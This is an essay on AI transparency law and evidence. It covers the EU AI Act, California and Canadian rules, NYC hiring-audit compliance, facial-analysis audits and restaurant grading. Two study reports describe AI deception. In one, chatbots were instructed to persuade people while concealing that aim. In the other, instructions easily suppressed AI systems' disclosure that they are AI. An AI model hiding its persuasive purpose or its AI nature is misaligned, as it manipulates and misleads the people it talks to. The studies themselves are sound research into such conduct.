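In the European Commission's current text, Article 11 requires the developer to write technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists nine items for this file. They include the system's version and its relation to earlier ones, the source of the training data, accuracy for specific groups of people, the risk management system, and changes made over the system's life. The file must also contain test logs, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

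These details would help an authority catch the outdated accuracy figure in the loan model's card, but the authority would first have to ask for the file. An equality body that suspected the system of treating group B badly could also obtain the file through the market surveillance authority, the national agency that enforces the Act. Small and medium-sized companies may give the same items in a simplified form, and since July 2026 somewhat larger companies may do so too.

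Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watch list. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, the log must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

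The bank's specification was more definite and required the model version and the reasons behind each refusal. A developer could argue that inputs, recommendations and times are enough for a loan system, and the wording of Article 12 doesn't clearly rule this out. The bank should therefore keep its requirement in the contract.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that deployers receive instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to them. The Act therefore requires the information to be true, at least for deployers. Of the five definitions of transparency compared at the start, only the IEEE's did the same. Instructions that repeated the loan model's figure of 79% would be incorrect even if the developer sincerely believed it.

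The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the human oversight it needs, and how to collect and interpret its logs. They need to give performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". Annex IV's item on group accuracy has no such qualification, although the annex's items apply only where relevant to the system. The 20-point gap between groups A and B could therefore appear in the authorities' file but not in the bank's instructions. The figure seems appropriate for a lender, but the developer makes that judgement first.

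### What the public receives

Article 50 contains four duties toward the public:

- Developers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Developers of generative systems must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers must tell people when they expose them to emotion recognition or to software that sorts people by biometric data.
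- Deployers must label deepfakes, and AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

The marking duty applied immediately to systems that came onto the market on or after 2 August 2026. Older systems had four more months.

A publisher needn't label AI-generated text if someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's official Q&A, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains that this review must examine the text's substance, not just its spelling. A deployer that publishes a deepfake can't rely on the developer's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools.

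Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires only limited disclosure in some cases. A shop that used emotion recognition on its customers would have to tell them so, but the article wouldn't require it to explain the purpose. Data protection law may require more.

Article 50 probably doesn't entitle the loan applicant to any disclosure. The Commission limits the first duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, and excludes those that merely collect data or work in the background. A web form that passes her income to a scoring model falls within that exclusion. If the bank added a chatbot to help her fill in the form, she would have to be told that the chatbot was AI, but Article 50 still wouldn't require anyone to tell her that software was scoring her application.

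Her protection comes from the high-risk rules. Deployers must inform people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them, according to a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. This duty starts on 2 December 2027. It should also cover the customer whose credit limit the bank cuts after scoring him overnight, because it doesn't depend on whether he interacted with the system. Separately, Article 86 lets people affected by certain decisions ask the deployer what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Neither provision requires anything like the bank's trial of its refusal letter, so an applicant could receive a lawful notice that she doesn't understand.

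National authorities handle most enforcement of Article 50, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling, which the Commission has judged adequate. Those that don't sign have to show compliance some other way and may receive more requests for information. The law firm Orrick's guide *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory whose marks didn't work could presumably still be in breach.

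### General-purpose models

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes separate duties that have applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models, the EU's legal term for foundation models. Article 53 requires different information for three audiences. The AI Office, which supervises these models within the Commission, and national authorities can request a technical file on training, testing and evaluation results. Companies that build on the model must receive enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties, though the developer may protect trade secrets. The public gets a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on an official template. Developers must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

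The law makes developers publish only one of the three sets of information, the training summary. This partly explains how a company can comply with the law and still score badly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts only public information.

Open-source developers don't have to prepare the file for authorities or the information for other companies if they publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, a category for the most capable ones. The bank that downloads an open model to read payslips may therefore have a weaker legal claim to information than a bank that buys access to a closed model. The exemption makes sense if open developers publish more anyway, but the Index gives only weak support for this because scores among open developers varied widely.

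### Who assesses a high-risk system before release

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the developer must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on documentation, logs and instructions. Depending on the system, either the developer or a notified body carries out the assessment. A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

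| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, not biometric (loans, hiring, exams) | The developer |
| Stand-alone, biometric | The developer or a notified body, as the developer chooses, if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the law on that product requires |

These rules come from Article 43 and, for products, from the 2026 amendments. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, and following one creates a legal presumption that the product complies. Where product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product because it has followed harmonised standards, the manufacturer keeps that option only if harmonised standards or official specifications also cover all the AI requirements. The amendments make clear that adding AI to a product doesn't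 in itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

The loan system's developer therefore assesses itself. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out three steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. Then it verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark found on many European products, and registers the system in an EU database.

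In this first-party assessment, the team that copied the old accuracy figure into the loan model's card could examine its own file, find a test report for every claim and sign the declaration in good faith. The procedure doesn't require anyone to repeat the test. An honest developer with a good internal reviewer would probably find the mistake, but the bank can't tell from the loan system's CE mark whether the developer had such a reviewer.

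A practical argument for self-assessment is that there might not be enough notified bodies to assess every hiring tool and credit model. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more stand-alone systems, and must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

The developer must assess a system again after a substantial modification, which the amended Act defines as a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, 2026). If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The developer could therefore avoid repeated assessments by describing future updates in advance, though Article 13 requires it to tell deployers about them.

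If the documentation is missing, the market surveillance authority can order the developer to supply it, and restrict or withdraw the system if the developer doesn't. The developer also risks a fine on the same scale as for breaching Article 50.

### The unfinished European standard

The Act describes the documents in general terms, and a European standard is meant to supply the detail on logging, transparency and human oversight. As of early December 2026, the standard is still unfinished.

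The European standards bodies first planned to cover all three subjects in one part of the standard. The comment period on that plan closed in November 2024, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, ISS. They have since given each subject its own part:

- **Logging (Part 1).** CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the draft of May 2026. National standards bodies reviewed it between 28 May and 27 July, according to the dates in ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).
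- **Transparency (Part 2).** StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists this as a separate draft with terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market.
- **Human oversight (Part 3).** DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards institute, invited public comments on a draft until 7 October 2026.

The Serbian catalogue doesn't mark the logging part as harmonised, so following the draft gives a developer no presumption of compliance. An international standard on AI logging is also unfinished. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists the standard's European edition for publication in June 2027, less than six months before the high-risk duties begin.

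A company that sells face recognition can't assess itself until there are standards or official specifications to apply. The loan system's developer can assess itself without any standard, but it then has fewer agreed criteria to judge its work by and has to describe in its file how it met each requirement.

### California and Canada

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a transparency report on their website by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must state the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

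Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. No official approves these documents before release, and the law doesn't require an outside audit.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's 3% rate would come to $15 million. The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A frontier developer that honestly misreported a test result might therefore avoid a penalty in California, though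 the result would still be incorrect under Article 13.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. Readers then know that something is missing, as they did with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic in November 2026.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies to the federal government's own systems. A department that wants software to make or support decisions about people fills in a questionnaire about the system's purpose, data and likely effects, and the department's steps to reduce harm. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels bring stricter duties, including peer review from the second level up and a requirement at the top two that a human make the final decision. The department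 must publish the results before using the system.

The department scores its own system, and its answers can remove a safeguard. If it earns at least 80% of the points for reducing harm, the questionnaire takes 15% off the system's impact score. A system with a raw score of 55% would then drop from the third level to the second, and the department could automate the final decision. But because the department has to publish its answers, applicants, journalists and lawyers can dispute them. Under the EU's Act, a bank that uses credit scoring must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, but it reports the results to an authority and doesn't have to publish them.

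| | EU, stand-alone high-risk system | California | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | The developer | The developer of a frontier model | The federal department |
| What it produces | Technical file, logging functions, instructions and a signed declaration | A public report at release; risk assessments and a framework from large developers | A public questionnaire with an impact score |
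| Who checks it | Usually the developer; authorities may check later | Nobody before release; the Attorney General may act later | The department, with peer reviewers at higher levels |
| If it is missing | Orders, withdrawal from the market, or fines | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Administrative measures inside government |

Canada's system gives the public the most information about an individual decision-making tool, but it has the weakest outside penalty because it rests on a government directive, not a statute. The EU requires much more documentation, but most of it goes only to authorities and customers. California requires public reports, but it defines their contents so broadly that a company could meet many of the requirements with an ordinary product page.

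### Compliance in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, gives some of the best evidence on whether organisations obey rules like these. Employers that use automated tools in hiring must tell the public and applicants, and have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. They must also publish a summary of the audit. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

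In the first year of enforcement, 155 student investigators searched for these disclosures from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

The figures don't show that more than 95% of the employers were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation and that substantially assist or replace a human decision, as the vendor's guide *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* explains. An employer might use no such tool, or might give its output so little weight that the law doesn't apply. The rules also let employers send the notice by post or email, or put it in a job advertisement, so a search of the employer's website could miss it.

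The employer decides whether its tool is covered, and outsiders usually can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues couldn't determine how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. Eighteen employers published the audit, which would be 4.6% if all 391 used covered tools, or 18% if only 100 did, including those 18. They called the result "null compliance" because a missing notice could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply.

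State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same number and found 17 potential cases, according to the compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some companies may account for more than one case, so the figure doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 broke the law, and it doesn't give a rate for the whole city. Still, a few borderline judgements can't explain the difference between one and 17.

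The audit found the enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department did little to look for breaches on its own initiative and has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

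Complaints are a poor way to find missing notices, since applicants who never learn that software screened them have no reason to complain. The department also had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city could criticise a published audit for being incomplete, but it could not easily tell whether the law covered an employer that published nothing.

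The EU's AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring developers to record their reasons before release if they claim that an Annex III system is exempt because it poses no significant risk. They must also register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. New York's law doesn't require employers to record why they think their tool isn't covered, so an inspector who finds no notice first has to find out how the employer hires.

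## Whether disclosure leads to accountability, and what it costs

Legislators usually make companies disclose information in the hope that the companies will then behave better. A company is accountable when somebody can make it answer for what it does and face consequences. Even if accountability requires transparency, as Winfield and colleagues argue, a company may be transparent and still answer to nobody. The claim that disclosure leads to accountability needs four premises:

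1. The information reaches someone with a stake in the system.
2. That person understands it.
3. That person can impose a consequence on the developer or deployer.
4. The developer or deployer changes the system, or its own conduct, in response.

Suppose the bank's software misreads payslips and wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a year. Each gets a letter showing the income figure the bank used. If 900 people open the letter and 76% of them understand it, as in the bank's trial, 684 could spot the mistake. If a third of those ask for a review and the bank corrects every case, 228 people get their loans and the other 772 remain wrongly refused. The software still misreads payslips, so it will wrongly refuse more people next year.

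But one reader may be enough to get the software fixed. A regulator who saw the complaints log could notice that 228 complaints had the same cause, and then order a repair. Whether a disclosure changes a system therefore depends less on how many people read it than on whether one of them has the power to act on it.

An assessor can examine all four premises before release, though some more directly than others:

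| Premise | What an assessor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches someone | Whether every refusal in the pilot produced a letter | Whether people open it |
| They understand it | A trial with applicants | How people read bad news about themselves |
| They can impose a consequence | A mock complaint; who has the legal or contractual power to act | Whether they will use that power |
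| The bank changes something | What the bank did after earlier complaints and failed tests | Whether it would make an expensive change |

Document reviews and tests of explanations mostly concern the first two premises, so an organisation can do well on both and still ignore everyone who writes to it.

### Reaching people with something they can use

AI systems don't always make even the simplest disclosure, that they are AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested for this across several providers and kinds of output. Most systems usually disclosed it, but disclosure failed in some common uses, and instructions could easily suppress it. The tests used only single exchanges in English, so they may have missed other failures.

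A disclosure may also be too general to help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book learns almost nothing from a "yes". She would need membership access, Shen and colleagues' term for a way to submit a text and find out whether it was in the data.

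*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the kind of notice that the EU's AI Act now requires. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked about a policy issue with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them with facts and hide this aim. One group saw no label, and another saw a prominent label stating that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

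| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 98% of those who saw it remembered it. This is probably because it told them nothing new, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect. It also made people judge the campaign's methods less acceptable and support stronger penalties against it, so it affected their willingness to impose consequences as well as their understanding.

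The experiment can't show which part of the instructions mattered. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. The result may also not apply to labels on images or articles, where people often can't tell that AI was involved. Reactions to such labels vary. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, cites research in which disclosing AI authorship made people appreciate artworks less, and other research in which it made viewers of short videos more willing to engage.

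Still, the experiment is a good test of Article 50's duty for chatbots. A campaign could meet that duty with a label that everyone sees, remembers and understands, and persuade people just as effectively as it would without the label.

### Who can impose a consequence

*Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. That audience also needs some power, which disclosure laws often fail to provide.

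Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels, the model for advocates of "nutrition labels for AI". In a 1994 random sample, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Random checks later stopped, and from 1998 to 2008 the agency obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

AB 2013 could be even less effective because it doesn't assign any agency to enforce it. California's Attorney General could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private person would have to show that she lost money because of the missing disclosure, which is much harder than showing that a company used her book. Even then, she could get only a court order or the return of her money.

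A developer that discloses honestly also gives copyright holders evidence against it. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Compared with $2,500, that sum gives a company a strong financial reason to disclose as little as possible. A false disclosure is also hard to detect, since a model may have learned from a text without reproducing it, and outsiders who have only the model can't check most statements about its data.

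Customers can sometimes press developers to disclose information when regulators don't. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the four companies that focus on business customers average 68 points out of 100, and the other nine average 29. Businesses can demand documents before signing a contract, which may explain part of the gap. But all four wrote their own reports for the Index, which raises scores, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39. The fall in average scores since 2024 suggests that customers aren't pushing most developers very hard.

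Customers also need alternatives. Shen and colleagues point out that developers train most large models on as much of the internet as they can collect, so a buyer who objects to one company's data may find the same problem with other companies. A loan applicant has more choice if several banks lend to people like her, but not if they all buy the same scoring system.

Auditors often lack power too. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists two obstacles: outside auditors have trouble getting full access to systems, and companies are not widely committed to carrying out audit recommendations. Even New York City, which requires hiring audits, sets no passing score.

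### A public audit that companies responded to

The best-known evidence that publicity can change AI products comes from facial analysis. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Their study, *Gender Shades*, compared error rates for lighter-skinned and darker-skinned men and women, and found the highest rates for darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018.

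Within seven months, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table gives the percentage-point gap between each system's error rates for its worst and best groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
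| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the three named companies, and overall error rates fell by 5.7 to 8.3 points. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so the audit very probably influenced those updates.

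The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested their systems in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The companies tested that year may also have improved mainly on this kind of test, since the first paper explained how to rebuild the set of photographs. The test also covered only one task, guessing gender. A later NIST study of 189 algorithms examined software that checks whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, the software falsely matched Asian and African-American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

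IBM's case also shows why someone other than the company should do the retest. IBM reported that its new version had an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence above 99%.

Outsiders started this process without any company first disclosing anything. They could run the test because the companies sold access to their software, and they published a simple number for several named competitors at once. The case supports independent testing with published results much more than it supports letting companies describe themselves. A loan applicant can't test a bank's system this way because she gets only one decision.

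### Restaurant grades

The most influential evidence on disclosure in general comes from restaurants. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A grade brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

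Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness, using this comparison:

effect = (Los Angeles after − Los Angeles before) − (rest of California after − rest of California before)

They also compared the result with admissions for digestive illnesses that don't come from food. They concluded that the cards had cut foodborne admissions by 20%, so the kitchens really were cleaner.

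The comparison works only if illness in both places would have followed the same trend without the cards. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and found that the trends differed. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California in the years before the cards, and Los Angeles admissions had been falling since a peak in about 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which hadn't changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

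The original model also assumed that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend in the comparison area, but one fell while the other rose. With Southern California as the comparison, the original model gave a drop of about 24%. When Ho and colleagues let the two trends differ, the estimate was a rise of about 2%, which is effectively zero.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that their result held when compared with the rest of California as a whole, but agreed that the decline wasn't significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. This could have happened if, for instance, restaurant chains raised standards everywhere, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the cards.

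Ho and colleagues didn't dispute the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, it is again unclear how much of the rise in scores came from lenient inspectors. Leniency is plausible, since Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Meanwhile, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades since the original study, and officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates Ho and colleagues identified.

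The effect of disclosure depends on where people see the information. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with the review site Yelp in San Francisco. Posting hygiene scores on the site reduced intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants with an alert were less likely to get another.

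The restaurant studies support the first three premises fairly well because customers saw the grades, understood them and spent their money accordingly. It is less clear whether restaurants improved anything besides their scores. A bank under pressure to close its 20-point gap might similarly change how it counts creditworthy applicants, so a regulator should recalculate the gap from the underlying records.

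### Seeing a system and governing it

Ananny and Crawford make a more basic criticism in *Seeing without knowing*. They argue that people often assume that being able to see a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. They list ten limitations of transparency as an ideal, and ask whether anyone can really open a "black box" and whether doing so would be enough.

Both steps can fail. The bank that published everything about its neural network still couldn't tell an applicant why it had refused her. A consumer group might prove that the model treats group B badly but have no power to make the bank change it. Looking inside the model may also distract people from causes outside it, such as a sales target that discourages loan officers from overriding a refusal.

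Perhaps the strongest reply is that people can govern a system without fully understanding it if they get the right information. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat decision-makers as agents who are supposed to serve the public but may serve themselves. An employer who can't watch an employee work can still look for suspicious patterns in the results, and Cofone and Strandburg propose doing the same with an algorithm's errors. If errors differ greatly between groups, or one kind of error is much more common than the other, they argue that the law should presume the decision-maker has to disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern.

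The loan system would meet both conditions. It refuses creditworthy applicants in group B twice as often as those in group A. Across both groups, it refuses 30% of the people who would repay and approves 15% of those who wouldn't. The bank loses money on a bad loan, whereas a wrongful refusal mostly harms the applicant, so the bank may have chosen a cut-off that suits itself. There may be a good explanation, but under this proposal the bank would have to give it.

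This answers the point about knowing more fully than the point about governing. A regulator can calculate error rates without access to the network's internal numbers, and Cofone and Strandburg argue that publishing such rates creates little risk of gaming or lost trade secrets. But someone still needs the power to order the further disclosure and act on it, and Ananny and Crawford are right that disclosure can't supply that power. Defenders can fairly respond that a regulator also needs information to use its power well.

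### Reasons that people are owed

Another argument for disclosure holds even if nobody changes anything as a result. A bank that uses claims about an applicant to make an important decision about her life owes her those claims and its reasons, because she is a person who can judge and answer them, not just a source of data. Similarly, a country's highest court should explain its judgment to the losing side, even though nobody can appeal.

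For this argument to hold, the information still has to reach her and make sense to her, and the reasons have to be true, but she doesn't need power over the bank and the bank doesn't need to change its model. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite the related idea that hidden influence is wrong because it conceals its purpose. On that view, a campaign wrongs someone by hiding that its chatbot is meant to persuade them, even if they would have reached the same opinion anyway.

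One objection is that private businesses such as banks, unlike courts, don't usually have to explain why they won't deal with someone. But being refused credit can affect where a person lives and whether she can work, and she may have few other lenders. Cofone and Strandburg argue that private decision-makers are also agents of the public to varying degrees, which would give them some of a public body's duties.

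The argument justifies less disclosure than its supporters may want. It entitles the applicant to know why she was refused, but it doesn't explain why a developer should publish the number of chips it used or send its test logs to an auditor. The case for those disclosures depends on their benefits.

### What disclosure costs

Disclosure can do harm as well as good, and the harm depends on the information disclosed. Common ways to reduce the harm are to publish a summary, delay publication, or show the information only to auditors.

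| Cost | Information that causes it | Would a summary help? | Would a delay help? | Would auditor-only access help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | Records about individuals | Yes, unless groups are very small | Very little | Yes |
| Weaker security | Flaws nobody has fixed, gaps in monitoring | Partly | Yes, if someone fixes the flaw | Yes |
| Lost trade secrets | Code, training methods, data sources | Yes | Yes, as the secret loses value | Yes |
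| Gaming | Exact criteria and cut-offs | Partly | Only if the criteria change | Yes |
| Reader overload | Long documents with no order of importance | Yes | No | Yes, if the auditor reports plainly |
| Unwarranted confidence | Unchecked or partial claims | It may make things worse | No | Yes, if the auditor reports what she couldn't check |

**Privacy.** The regulator needs the full table of loan decisions, but publishing it would expose people's finances. Error rates by group are usually safe to publish, but if a small branch reports that it refused one of its two applicants from group B, the one who got a loan learns that the other didn't. Membership access can also expose people, since confirming that someone's record is in a dataset of defaulters reveals that they defaulted. Fixing a fault that a disclosure reveals can invade privacy too. After the facial-analysis audit, IBM built a more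 varied dataset from Flickr photographs of people who hadn't agreed to that use.

**Security.** If the bank announced that its software accepts a certain kind of forged payslip, it would receive more of them. Delaying disclosure works well here because the information is much less dangerous once the bank has fixed the flaw. The facial-analysis researchers gave companies about two months' notice before publishing, following a practice from computer security. The delay needs a fixed end date, or the company can avoid publicity by never finishing the repair.

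**Trade secrets.** A rival could copy a training method from a detailed description, though it might also improve on it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that some secrecy claims are genuine but warn against taking every claim at face value, because secrecy also hides bias and poor work. A useful test is whether a competitor could build anything with the information. Nobody could rebuild the loan model from its error rates, so the bank can't reasonably call them a trade secret.

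**Gaming.** Cofone and Strandburg use "gaming" only for behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve. A loan applicant who overstates her income is gaming the system, but one who pays off a credit card because the bank's letter mentioned her debt is doing what the bank should want. Gaming wastes effort and makes the bank's model less accurate. Publishing the main factors creates less risk of gaming than publishing exact weights and cut-offs, and the bank can check payslips in either case. Cofone and Strandburg also cite research in which transparency could improve a model's predictions even when some people gamed it.

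Companies can also game disclosure rules. Shen and colleagues describe how more American food products listed the allergen sesame as an ingredient after labels had to disclose it. Producers were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting sesame than for leaving it out. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which ones mattered.

Too much disclosure can overwhelm readers. Shen and colleagues report that American home buyers may face 50 disclosure forms for a federal home loan and can't take in the risks. They recommend writing detailed disclosures for journalists, researchers and nonprofits, who can explain them to everyone else. *Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, reports that ordinary model cards often fail to inform non-specialists, and that Anthropic therefore added a simpler report. A company that writes its own summary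 also chooses what to leave out, so readers should still be able to check it against the full document.

A disclosure can make people trust a system more than they should. In the apartment-price experiments, people who could see a model's weights were worse at correcting its most obvious mistake. Official-looking documents may have the same effect on a whole organisation if managers assume somebody has checked them. Shen and colleagues mention "transparency-washing", in which companies deliberately create the impression of change without making substantial changes. Stating who checked each claim, and how, helps more than withholding information.

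### Different access for different people

Most of these drawbacks depend on who receives the information, so an organisation can often reduce them by varying what it discloses to each audience. The IEEE draft already does this for safety certifiers. At the lowest level, they see documents about how the developer tested the system. Higher levels may require source code, everything needed to repeat the tests, and the composition and origin of the training data.

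For the loan system, an applicant could receive her own figures and the factors that most affected the decision. The public could see error rates by group, and rival lenders would get nothing more. An auditor could examine individual decisions, the code and the training data under a confidentiality agreement.

Tiered access leaves the public relying on whatever the auditor is allowed to publish. It is also a poor substitute for telling applicants why they were refused. An auditor can confirm that the bank had reasons, but if the bank has a duty to give applicants those reasons, giving them to the auditor doesn't fulfill that duty.

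AI Verify's exceptions for sensitive information and ISO/IEC 12792's weighing of costs and benefits both allow such limits. These provisions are sensible, but a broad reading could leave nothing to disclose. If the bank may withhold anything "commercially sensitive", it can withhold its 20-point gap, because publishing the gap might drive customers away.

Losing customers is one of the consequences meant to make the bank improve, so it can't justify secrecy the way exposing someone's finances can. A workable exception would require the bank to name each item it withholds, the harm publication would do, who can see the item instead, and when the restriction ends. The bank should also have to prove the harm, since an applicant can't argue against withholding an item when she doesn't know what it contains.
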